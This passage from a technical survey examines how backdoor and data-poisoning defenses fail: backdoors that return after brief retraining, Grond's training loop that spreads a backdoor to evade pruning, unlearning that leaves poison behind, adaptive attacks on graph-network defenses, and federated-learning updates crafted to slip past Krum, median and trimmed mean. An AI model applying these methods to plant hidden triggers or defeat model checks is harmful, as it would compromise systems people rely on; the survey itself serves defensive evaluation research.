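| CIFAR-10, VGG | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

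They concluded that repaired models are significantly more vulnerable than clean ones. The results on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, support this, but the CIFAR-10 results, which supplied the headline figures, barely do. On CIFAR-10, most of the apparent re-activation also happens in a clean model, which has no backdoor. For query attacks, the gap between repaired and clean models is three percentage points. Without Neural Cleanse, whose failed repairs raise the average, the other five repairs average 57.6%, against 57.0% for clean models.

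The transfer attack is the most worrying of the three in practice because the attacker needs no access to the repaired model. A dishonest supplier already has the backdoored model and can try the likely repairs on it. But the comparison with clean models covers only the other two attacks, so it is hard to tell how much of the transfer result is due to the backdoor. The repaired models are still vulnerable to an informed attacker, though on CIFAR-10 the evidence that the repairs failed to remove the backdoor is weaker than the first table suggests.

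### Backdoors that return after brief retraining

A different test avoids most of this problem. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the old trigger and the attacker's label. They reasoned that so few examples cannot teach a clean model a backdoor, so a repaired model that learns it this quickly must have kept some of the original backdoor.

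They chose the numbers with that in mind. Five images with a small patch had no effect on a clean model, but ten would have raised its attack success rate significantly. They also included an ideal repair, "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with correct labels. These are average success rates over four attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
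|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| i-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |

This is much stronger evidence that the repairs hide backdoors without removing them, because the same treatment hardly changed the models that had never been poisoned. Min, Qin and two of their co-authors on this paper also developed FST, so this is another case of researchers exposing a weakness in their own defense.

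Retraining the repaired model is mostly out of scope as an attack, because it takes more power than the defense was designed to handle. It could still happen by accident or indirectly. Users often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, and an attacker might get a few images containing the trigger into that data.

Min and colleagues also built an attack that leaves the repaired weights alone. They trained a small network φ to add a perturbation to each image, so that the repaired model would respond to the changed image as the retrained model responds to the original. Their first version fooled clean models too, so by their own account it was probably finding something like adversarial examples. They then added a second term and minimized

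S(f_retrained(x), f_repaired(x + εφ(x))) + α · L(f_exact(x + εφ(x)), y)

S measures the difference between two models' outputs, ε is 16/255, and y is the correct label. The new term penalizes any perturbation that fools the exactly purified model, which stands in for a clean one. The resulting perturbations raised the success rate on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average. They had little effect on clean models, or on repaired models when the image lacked the trigger.

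A surviving backdoor would produce that pattern, but the second term also produces some of it by design. An optimizer can sometimes find a perturbation that fools one clean model but not another, so running the whole procedure against a clean model would have been a stronger control. The name "query-based" also understates the access required, since the attacker needs a copy of the repaired model to retrain before the attack starts. Perturbations made for a model repaired one way worked 32.1% of the time on models repaired in other ways.

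### When the defender knows which examples are poisoned

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which should make unlearning easier. Retraining without those examples would solve the problem completely, so they limited each method to 10% of the original training computation.

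One test used poison that ruins overall accuracy. Much as in Koh and colleagues' KKT attack, the attacker picks a bad model and crafts examples that make training converge to it. With 2.5% poison, a CIFAR-10 classifier fell to 69.6% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for one retrained without the poison. Continuing to train on the remaining data brought it back to 86.7%. SCRUB, which trains the model to imitate a teacher on some examples and not on others, reached 84.2%. Retraining only the last few layers from scratch left accuracy at 43.3%, and reversing the gradient updates for the poisoned examples reduced the model to random guessing.

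The paper's title is a little too strong for this kind of poison, because the simplest method recovered about 17 of the 20 lost points. But no method worked in every test. The simplest one typically failed against poison aimed at particular test images. Gradient reversal, which had wrecked the classifier in the first test, did help against such targeted poison in image models, but not in GPT-2, a small language model.

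Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a harmless poison that acts as a tracer. They add random noise ξ, of scale ε, to some training images and later compute

⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original image. If the model has no memory of the noise, this averages zero. After unlearning it often did not, even when the standard test for whether a model remembers an example found almost nothing.

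Experiments on simple linear models support two possible reasons for the failures. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a short repair may end before it reverses the change. The second is that they move the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the updates from clean data, so more clean training would not undo the damage.

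These are failed re-evaluations rather than adaptive breaks, since the attackers fixed their poison without regard to unlearning. Many of the methods were also designed for privacy requests, where someone wants their data deleted. A real defender would rarely have the full list of poisoned examples, and the effect of a partial list is hard to predict. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, even retraining after deleting 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove their effects, yet a method that dampens selected weights removed a simple patch backdoor when given only 10% of them. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for testing unlearning, likewise found that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

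### Twelve attacks, seventeen defenses

In the attacks described so far, the attacker acts again after the repair. A supplier could also prepare beforehand by training a backdoor that repairs cannot easily remove. Xu and Koffas first checked whether existing attacks already do this. They assembled 12 attacks and 17 defenses: nine repairs, five detectors for backdoored models, two detectors for triggered inputs, and one method that finds poisoned data during training.

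Several of the attacks were presented as stealthy. Some use triggers that people can't see, and others keep triggered and clean images close together in the latent representation, which clustering filters examine. Almost none had been tested against many defenses that work on the weights. On CIFAR-10, each of the 12 attacks fell below a 60% success rate against at least one repair. The table shows some of them, along with Grond, which Xu and Koffas then designed.

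| Attack | No repair | Average after 4 pruning methods | Average after 5 fine-tuning methods | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 2.8% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% | 24.0% |
| DFST (attacker trains the model) | 100% | 28.4% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
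| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 80.1% |

The warping in WaNet's images is nearly invisible, yet the attack did worse than a crude patch. Xu and Koffas think a faint trigger forces the network to develop a stronger internal response to it. They measured how much the trigger changed each neuron's output, and a few neurons stood out in the backdoored models. Deleting those neurons removed the backdoor in all ten attacks they examined this way, with little loss of accuracy. A defender can't take this measurement without the trigger, but the better repairs seem to find roughly the same neurons.

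These tests used a poisoning rate of 5%, about eight times the share of data that Qi and colleagues altered for Adaptive-Blend. The attack's low scores are therefore weak evidence of how it performs when run as its inventors intended.

FT-SAM beat all 12 older attacks on CIFAR-10 but did worse on a 200-class set of larger photographs. Xu and Koffas tried eight older attacks on that set, and three still succeeded at least 76% of the time after the repair. FT-SAM therefore failed a re-evaluation against older attacks.

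### Training a backdoor to survive repair

Grond spreads the backdoor over many neurons so that none stands out. Its trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 8/255. The attacker optimizes the pattern on another model to make any image look more like the target class, then adds it to training images that already belong to that class, so their labels are correct.

After every training epoch the attacker runs a pruning defense on the model. For each channel k in a layer, let σₖ be an upper bound on how strongly the channel can react to a change in its input, the quantity that CLP uses. Whenever

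σₖ > mean(σ) + u · std(σ)

with u a fixed threshold, the attacker replaces the channel's weights with the layer's average. (Setting them to zero, as ordinary pruning does, stopped the training from converging.) The next epoch has to rebuild the backdoor without that channel, and over many rounds the backdoor spreads out.

Grond requires the attacker to control training. A repair that claims to fix finished models from untrusted suppliers has to withstand such an attacker, and by that standard Grond breaks the nine repairs on CIFAR-10. CLP is the clearest case, because Grond trains the model directly against CLP's criterion. The result is out of scope for a defender who trains the model personally and fears only poisoned data.

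Grond's success rate was at least 80% after each of the nine repairs at a 5% poisoning rate, and at least 76% at a 0.5% rate. On the larger photographs, it averaged 92.2% over three repairs. None of the five model detectors flagged more than 5 of 20 Grond models at any poisoning rate. The defense that searches for poisoned training data found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images at a 5% rate, but at 2.5% it found 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged more than 7,000 clean ones.

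One of Xu and Koffas's experiments suggests that Grond's trigger depends on the backdoor, even though the trigger is itself an adversarial pattern and might fool any model. They trained a newer type of network with the same kind of trigger, with and without the pruning step. After FT-SAM, the attack's success rate was 92.0% with pruning and 2.4% without it. If the pattern fooled networks on its own, it should have kept working in both cases.

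The researchers who built Grond also tried two defenses tailored to it. Deleting the neurons that respond most to its trigger also lowered clean accuracy, which suggests that the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task. Adding noise to the weights cut accuracy from 94% to 84% and left the attack's success rate at 99.7%. These results don't rule out a repair that works, and the researchers had little reason to search at length for a way to defeat their own attack.

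### Repairs that try to go further

Min and colleagues looked for what distinguishes exact purification from the repairs that failed their retraining test. They mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

One test of a repair mixes the repaired model's weights with the backdoored model's in varying proportions. For most repairs, the backdoor succeeded more than 20% of the time once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it stayed inactive until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. The ordinary repairs had apparently stopped as soon as the trigger failed, when the weights were still close to the backdoored ones.

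Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the model further from the backdoored one. At each step it moves the current weights a distance ρ back toward the backdoored model, calculates the update that would remove the backdoor from there, and applies it to the current weights. It uses triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, since the defender doesn't have the real ones. After the retraining test, the attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.6%, compared with 92.1% for BTI-DBF alone. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet.

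The CIFAR-10 figures used different values of ρ for different attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose ρ this way. For one attack, the success rate returned to 33.3% with a ρ of 0.1 but was 2.7% with a ρ of 0.5. Min and colleagues suggest raising ρ as far as clean accuracy allows.

PAM has held up only in part. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) confirmed that it resists retraining after some conventional attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, but found that it fails after three others, including Narcissus, and against adaptive attacks. The same paper proposes a successor, BI-BAU, which kept the average attack success rate to 12.5% after retraining, close to the 10.0% achieved by an idealized repair, and to 5.8% after the query-based attack. These results come from BI-BAU's inventors, and the method is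 only months old.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) also used retraining to test repairs, this time on a larger model with seven billion parameters that answers in text about images. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, retraining on 50 poisoned examples was enough to bring the backdoor back to a high success rate. The backdoor returned considerably more slowly after the paper's own repair, OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses.

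A stronger repair may also do damage that is hard to see in average accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that unlearning a backdoor can disproportionately harm accuracy on the class the attacker targeted. On a ten-class dataset, a ten-point loss in one class lowers overall clean accuracy by only one point.

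## Graph neural networks: the same defenses under both kinds of attack

The defenses described so far are hard to compare with the broken adversarial-example defenses, because different people attacked different methods with different amounts of effort. Graph neural networks allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can test the same defense against both poisoning and test-time attacks.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In the citation graphs that most of this research uses, each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation. The network has to predict every paper's subject from its words and its links to other papers. The standard design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), computes each layer as

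H_next = σ(Â H W)

H holds a row of numbers for each node, W holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Multiplying by Â, a scaled table of the edges, replaces each node's row with a weighted average over its neighbors. A few false citations can therefore change the prediction for a paper. Adding or deleting edges before training is called poisoning, and doing so after training is called evasion, the graph version of an adversarial example.

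Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, attacked seven defenses both ways.

### Seven defenses, chosen in advance

They sorted 49 published defenses by technique and chose seven, taking one or two from most categories, usually the most cited with public code. They left out adversarial training. They chose the seven before running any experiments and reported the results for all of them, so they could not have picked only the defenses that failed.

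- **Jaccard-GCN** deletes edges between nodes with few features in common.
- **SVD-GCN** replaces the table of edges with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its main patterns.
- **ProGNN** learns a cleaned-up graph together with the network's weights.
- **GRAND** blanks out random features during training and rewards the network for predicting the same thing each time.
- **GNNGuard** filters out edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer.
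- **RGCN** represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to features with high variance.
- **Soft-Median-GDC** replaces the average over neighbors with an approximate median, which outliers affect less.

SVD-GCN, GRAND and GNNGuard were originally tested only against poisoning, and Jaccard-GCN only against evasion. The other three defenses had been tested against both. The usual test was to attack a simplified, undefended GCN and then run the defense on the altered graph.

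Only two of the seven defenses, SVD-GCN and Soft-Median-GDC, had faced an adaptive attack from their designers. The attack on SVD-GCN made fractional changes throughout the table of edges. This gave it more freedom than an attacker who can only add or delete whole edges, but it still did less damage than the 2022 attack. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), which introduced Soft-Median-GDC, ran gradient attacks directly on the defense. Geisler worked on both that paper and the 2022 study.

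Several defenses came from examining the edges that one attack, often a method called Nettack, had added to a graph and finding a property that distinguished them. These defenses filter out edges with that property, but an attacker who knows the property can choose edges that lack it.

### Building the attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues used two citation graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer, each with a few thousand nodes. In global attacks, which try to lower accuracy on the whole test set, the attacker could change up to 15% of the edges. In local attacks, which target a single node, the attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the node had neighbors.

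An edge is either present or absent, so projected gradient descent needs an adjustment. The attacker gives every possible edge a probability of being flipped and updates these probabilities with gradients, keeping the expected number of flips within the budget. The attacker then uses these probabilities to draw several random sets of flips and keeps the most harmful one.

SVD-GCN needed more work because its low-rank step, LRA, has very unstable gradients. If A is the clean table of edges and δ the attacker's changes, the defense computes LRA(A + δ). For the gradient calculation only, the researchers replaced this with

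LRA(A) + δ ∘ Weight(A)

Here ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and Weight(A) estimates how well each possible edge fits the main patterns that the approximation keeps. The same technique defeated thermometer encoding, and the final test again used the real defense. The resulting attack mostly added edges to nodes that already had many. The nodes it involved had 20 edges on average, compared with two or three in the attacks on the other models.

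ProGNN took more trial and error to attack. The first poisoned graphs worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. The researchers fixed this by training several copies with different seeds and attacking a random one at each step. They also dropped a term that was slow to compute from ProGNN's training objective and started the search from a graph that had worked against the plain GCN.

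A first working attack took about half an hour against Jaccard-GCN and three days against SVD-GCN. The researchers also adjusted each defense's settings to make it more robust without lowering its clean accuracy, and did the same for the undefended GCN.

### Gradients through training

An evasion attacker can treat the network's weights θ as fixed. A poisoning attacker has to solve

maximize ℓ_attack(θ*, A′) over all permitted graphs A′

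where θ* = the weights with the lowest ℓ_train(θ, A′)

This has the same two layers as Koh and colleagues' attack on spam filters, but instead of estimating how the final weights would shift, the attacker can follow the training itself. Each training step computes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇ℓ_train(θₖ, A′)

where η is the learning rate. Every set of weights therefore depends on A′, and after T steps the chain rule gives

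dℓ_attack/dA′ = ∂ℓ_attack/∂A′ + (∂ℓ_attack/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA′)

The term ∂ℓ_attack/∂A′ is an edge's direct effect on the finished network's predictions, which is all that evasion requires. The product after it is the edge's effect on the weights. To calculate that product, the attacker records the whole training run and works backward through every step. Metattack, an existing attack, uses this gradient to flip one edge at a time. Mujkanovic and colleagues combined the gradient with projected gradient descent to make Meta-PGD, which often worked better than Metattack.

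Recording a whole run is practical because the networks and graphs are small. Most of the experiments take a few hours on graphics cards that were already several years old in 2022, although ProGNN and GRAND take several days. The computation needed rises quickly with graph size. A graph with 3,000 nodes has about 4.5 million possible edges, and one with 170,000 nodes has more than 14 billion. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tried seven attacks on a graph of about the larger size, and only three finished within the 120-hour limit.

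### The scores

To compare defenses without picking a single number of changed edges, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against that number. They measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a simple network that ignores edges, stopping where the two meet, since beyond that point a defender would do better to discard the graph. A score of 0 means the defense does no better than the simple network, and 100 means perfect accuracy however many edges are changed.

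The table gives scores for global attacks on Cora ML. "Carried over" means the attacker designed the changes for the undefended GCN and then applied them to the defense.

| Model | Poisoning, carried over | Poisoning, adaptive | Evasion, carried over | Evasion, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | – | 12 | – | 21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20 | 10 | 31 | 18 |
| SVD-GCN | 15 | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| ProGNN | 14 | 10 | 27 | 21 |
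| GRAND | 16 | 13 | 36 | 23 |
| GNNGuard | 26 | 10 | 39 | 15 |
| RGCN | 15 | 11 | 28 | 22 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 18 | 12 | 40 | 29 |

Every defense seems to beat the undefended network against attacks carried over from other models, but most of that advantage disappears against adaptive attacks. GNNGuard looked like the best poisoning defense, with a score of 26, but an adaptive attack lowered its score to 10. The undefended GCN also scored 10 against its worst attack, which was originally built to attack ProGNN.

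SVD-GCN did far worse than no defense. Its accuracy fell to 24% when the attacker poisoned 2.5% of the edges, and to 9% under an evasion attack that changed 5% of them. Yet *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reported 78.4% for SVD-GCN on Cora, a closely related graph, after Metattack poisoned it with a 5% budget.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, ran their own adaptive evasion attacks on Cora ML. With 5% of edges changed, the undefended GCN's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 75.3%. Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard, RGCN, GRAND and ProGNN all ended between 73.9% and 76.5%. Only Soft-Median did clearly better, at 78.6%.

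SVD-GCN and GNNGuard are broken as poisoning defenses, since their designers presented them as protection against poisoned graphs and the attacker changed only edges. The common assumption in this field that the attacker can see the graph but not the model relies on keeping the method secret, though a designer might cite it to call the attacks out of scope. RGCN and ProGNN failed less badly, leaving the user about as well off as with no defense.

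### Do poisoning defenses hold up better?

Across the seven defenses in the table, switching from carried-over to adaptive attacks lowered the average score by about 45% for poisoning and 43% for evasion. The best defense beat the undefended network by eight points under evasion and by no more than three points under poisoning.

The global attacks are the fairest comparison. The local poisoning attacks only reused changes found for evasion, so those results may make the defenses look stronger than they are. Results also varied between the two graphs. GRAND, for example, did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML.

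After more than 453,000 training runs, Ngo and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They found that poisoning was generally easier to defend against than evasion on graphs where linked nodes tend to be alike. Against Nettack, defenses cut the average error on targeted nodes from 53.6% to 23.6% for poisoning, but only from 49.1% to 32.2% for evasion. GNNGuard performed best, with errors of about 5–6% when the attacker changed one edge per target.

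However, they deliberately left out attacks tailored to each defense. They aimed one general attack directly at the defended models, which made little difference, but GNNGuard's results in the 2022 study show how much a tailored attack can matter. A crude attack that chooses edges from node degrees and features, without gradients, also beat the six published attacks in 18 of 45 poisoning tests on defended networks, which suggests the published attacks were poorly suited to the defenses.

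The advantage that defenses had under poisoning also reversed on Squirrel, a graph where linked nodes often belong to different classes. A defense called RUNG kept errors below 3% under evasion, but errors reached 20.5% under poisoning.

### What does not carry over to larger models

In these experiments, the network trains and makes its predictions on the same poisoned graph, so a false edge both distorts training and changes the input at test time. Part of the success of graph poisoning is therefore due to evasion. Poisoning an image dataset to lower overall accuracy has no such test-time effect, because the test images stay clean. Backdoor attacks do change the test input, but none of the graph attacks here tried to plant a backdoor.

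The attacker also knew the whole graph and could retrain the victim's network many times. Recording and differentiating through the full training of a large image or language model would take a great deal of computation, and someone who posts text on the web sees little of the rest of the training data, so filters for large datasets might not fail as easily. The comparison does show that graph defenses had looked more robust to poisoning than they were, because their designers had tested them against weak attacks.

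### Defenses since 2022

Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered graphs as a "unit test" for new defenses, but passing it is weak evidence that a defense will withstand an attack designed for it. If SVD-GCN had been tested only on the graphs made for the other models, as a new defense would be, its lowest poisoning score would have been 14, better than the undefended network's 10. An attack designed for SVD-GCN lowers its score to 2.

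*GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the released graphs to test a defense for networks already trained on clean data. The defender keeps the network's weights fixed and learns small vectors to add to the features of suspicious nodes, such as those with few neighbors or neighbors unlike themselves. Song and colleagues report better resilience than existing methods under both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks, but the graphs they call adaptive were adapted to the seven older defenses. An attacker who knew GPromptShield's rules could look for changes that don't make a node suspicious.

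Hou and colleagues did attack their own defense, RUNG, directly. They started from a weakness in median-like methods, which give a neighbor at distance y a weight of about 1/y. The neighbor's pull is its weight times its distance, so every false neighbor pulls with a force of 1, and enough of them can still move the result. RUNG uses the weight

max(0, 1/y − 1/γ)

so the pull is 1 − y/γ, which falls to zero at the cutoff γ. In local evasion attacks with a budget of twice the target's number of neighbors, Soft-Median's accuracy fell to 8.7% and RUNG's only to 69.3%. A network that ignored the edges scored 72.6%, so under such heavy attack RUNG mainly avoids being misled by the graph. With no attack it scored 84.0%. These adaptive tests come from RUNG's inventors. Mujkanovic and colleagues advise attackers to smooth out hard cutoffs like γ, because a gradient attack gets no signal about edges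 beyond them.

A defense can also come with a proof of robustness. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) divides the graph into subgraphs and trains on those, which limits how much a given number of changes can affect the final prediction. In node classification, it guarantees the predictions for some of the test nodes against any attack that makes up to 25 changes, and it usually lowers ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points or less. For comparison, poisoning 2.5% of a graph with 5,000 edges means changing 125 of them.

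## Federated learning: robust ways of combining updates

In federated learning, many participants train one model together over a series of rounds without sharing their data. A malicious participant can try a new attack in every round, whereas an attacker who poisons a graph or a photo collection has to choose the changes before training starts. Google uses federated learning to train next-word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard, and Apple uses it for Siri.

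In each round, a central server sends the current model to all participants or a random selection of them. Each recipient trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back an update, which lists a change for every weight. The server combines the updates into one and applies it to the model.

The server never sees the data, so it cannot filter out poisoned examples and can only limit the damage when it combines the updates. It usually averages them, which lets a single participant ruin the result. Suppose five participants report changes of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for one weight. The average is 1.06. If the participant with 1.2 sends −50 instead, the average becomes −9.18, while the median only moves from 1.1 to 1.0.

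Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that no linear combination of the updates can withstand even one malicious participant, as *GuardFed* (2025) recounts. Researchers therefore developed rules that ignore or discard extreme values. With n participants, of whom at most m are malicious, the best-known rules are:

- **Median:** take the middle value for each weight separately.
- **Trimmed mean:** for each weight, drop the m largest and m smallest values and average the rest. In the example, this drops −50 and 1.3 and gives 0.93.
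- **Krum:** for each update, add up the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbors. Adopt the single update with the lowest total and discard the others. In the example, Krum picks 1.1.
- **Bulyan:** use Krum repeatedly to select n − 2m updates, then average the n − 4m values closest to the median for each weight. This stops an attacker who changes one weight enormously and leaves the others alone, which Krum can miss.

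The papers that introduced the first three rules claimed protection with up to just under half of the participants malicious. Bulyan's limit is about a quarter. But the attacker in the example still moved the median a little, and could have moved it just as far by sending 0.6, which would not have looked strange.

### Hiding in the normal spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this observation. Honest updates differ from one another because the participants train on different data. For each weight, let μ be the average of the honest values and σ their standard deviation. Every malicious participant sends

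μ + zσ

The attackers choose z so that a few honest participants' updates are probably even further from the mean than their own. If 24 of 50 participants are malicious, they need two honest updates beyond their value to form a majority and control the median. The other 48 of 50, or 0.96, correspond to z = 1.75 on a normal curve. The attackers can estimate μ and σ from their own data, so they don't need to know the honest updates or the server's rule.

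The same update can defeat Krum, because honest updates are not especially close to the average when the model has many weights. If the model has d weights that vary independently, the squared distance is about 2dσ² between two honest updates and about (1 + z²)dσ² between a malicious update and an honest one. When z is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other.

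In the main test on CIFAR-10, 20% of the participants were malicious and shifted every weight by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with trimmed mean. These are presumably relative losses, since the unattacked model was only 59.6% accurate. Krum's model would then have ended at about 20% accuracy. Plain averaging lost the least, 28%, because it diluted the malicious updates with all the honest ones. But a server could hardly rely on plain averaging, since a single enormous update would still ruin the average.

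For 12 attackers among 51 participants, the formula gives a maximum z of about 0.6, but the experiments used larger shifts of 1 and 1.5. The attack therefore did damage even where its values were probably too extreme to become the median.

Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors. They trained a model to respond to a bright square in the corner of an image, then kept each weight within 0.2 standard deviations of the average. With 24% of participants malicious, the trigger worked on 81% of CIFAR-10 images under trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum.

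### Optimizing against each rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tailored their attack to the server's rule. Let w be the model that the server would compute without an attack, and w′ the one it computes with the attack. Let s hold +1 for every weight that honest training would raise in this round and −1 for every weight it would lower. The attackers try to maximize

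s · (w − w′)

so that the model moves as far as possible in the opposite direction. A small push repeated over hundreds of rounds can add up to a very different model.

Against Krum, one attacker submits the model w_received − λs, where w_received is the model the server last sent out. The attackers start with a large λ and halve it until their own run of Krum selects this model. The other attackers submit nearly identical models to give it close neighbors. Against trimmed mean and median, the attackers send values just beyond the honest range, on the side that opposes the honest change. Even if the server trims these values, it keeps more honest values from that end than from the other.

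The table gives the error rates of neural networks trained by 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The attackers knew the rule for combining updates but saw only their own data. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, and CH-MNIST contains images of tissue from cancer patients.

| Rule | MNIST: no attack | MNIST: attack | Fashion-MNIST: no attack | Fashion-MNIST: attack | CH-MNIST: no attack | CH-MNIST: attack |
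|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 16% | 90% | 29% | 73% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 10% | 26% | 17% | 69% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 17% | 57% |

Random updates had almost no effect on the two MNIST-style datasets.

Fang and colleagues also tried poisoning the data in advance. They ran a leading data poisoning method for ten days on one graphics processor to produce 240 poisoned examples for a training set of 6,000. In ordinary training, these raised the error of a simple classifier from 10% to 16%. When the attackers spread them over 20 of 100 participants, the three robust rules (Krum, trimmed mean and median) limited the increase to one or two percentage points. Sending malicious updates instead raised the error from 23% to 85% with Krum, from 12% to 27% with trimmed mean, and from 13% to 19% with median.

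The difference comes partly from timing. A data poisoner has to predict how each example will affect a whole training run, whereas a malicious participant receives the current model, calculates what the server's rule would do with a proposed update, and adjusts it before sending it. If one round goes badly, the participant can try again in the next. An adaptive attack therefore takes much less computation here than the attacks on graph networks did, because those had to trace gradients back through training.

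### A better search

The third attack, from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, showed how much the second had left undone. Fang and colleagues always pushed in the same kind of direction and settled for the first λ that worked. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead sent

g + γp

where g is the average of the honest updates the attackers know and p is a harmful direction. They chose p from three candidates by simulating a small federation, for example with 20 honest participants and four attackers. They then raised and lowered γ in ever smaller steps to find the most damaging value that the server's rule would let through.

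Another version of the attack works when the attacker does not know the rule. It makes γ as large as possible while keeping the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

The comparison used CIFAR-10, divided evenly among 50 participants, 10 of them malicious. No attacker saw the honest participants' updates. The last four columns show accuracy lost, in percentage points.

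| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Baruch and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | New attack, rule known | New attack, rule unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 18.1 | 19.8 | 43.1 | 30.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 19.4 | 12.9 | 45.0 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5% | 19.7 | 12.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 30.0 | 11.8 | 34.6 | 41.1 |

The last column uses the better of two variants of the new attack, which somewhat favors it. Losses were smaller on handwritten digits, where median lost about four points. On Purchase, a dataset with 100 classes, trimmed mean lost less than two points under either of the older attacks but 22 under the new one. Tests of trimmed mean on Purchase in 2020, using both adaptive attacks published by then, would have given good reason to call it safe.

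Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also broke a defense that Fang and colleagues had proposed. In that defense, the server computes the combined model with and without each update, tests both versions on a small validation set, and rejects the updates that do the most harm. The attack sends enormous updates. The rule for combining updates, such as trimmed mean, removes them in both calculations, so the results hardly differ and a malicious update scores no worse than an honest one. The server then accepts some of the malicious updates, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 11%, roughly the same as random guessing.

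Their own replacement, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC), applies the idea behind the spectral signatures filter to updates, using a random subset of the weights to save computation. Its largest loss on CIFAR-10 was 6.3 points, under an attack they designed for DnC. Its advantage was less consistent on handwriting data that differed between participants.

### What the proofs had guaranteed

Krum, trimmed mean, median and Bulyan all came with mathematical guarantees, and none of the attacks disproved them. For trimmed mean, the theorem limits the error to the order of

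m/(n√k) + 1/√(nk)

where k is the number of training examples per participant. It assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. The expression leaves out constant factors, so 1/√k and 100/√k count as the same. An attack can multiply a model's error several times over without violating such a bound. Fang and colleagues demonstrated this on logistic regression, a simple model covered by the guarantees, where trimmed mean's error rose from 12% to 23%. Their participants had unevenly distributed data, however, and the rules were designed for data that is alike. That may explain part of the damage, but the CIFAR-10 tests in *Manipulating the Byzantine* used evenly distributed data and still found large losses.

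Neural networks don't have a strongly convex loss, so a proof of convergence guarantees only that training converges, and the resulting model may be poor. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr saw this happen in their attacks.

Many of the proofs also bound how far the combined update can be from the true average, but don't ensure that the two point the same way. If the true average for a weight is 0.1 and the rule guarantees an error of at most 0.3, the result could be −0.2, which moves the weight in the wrong direction. This matters more as training progresses, because honest updates shrink.

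The theorems therefore remain valid, but Krum, trimmed mean, median and Bulyan are broken as practical defenses for neural networks. The attackers made up 20–24% of the participants, fewer than the rules are claimed to tolerate, and changed only their own updates.

### How many attackers are realistic?

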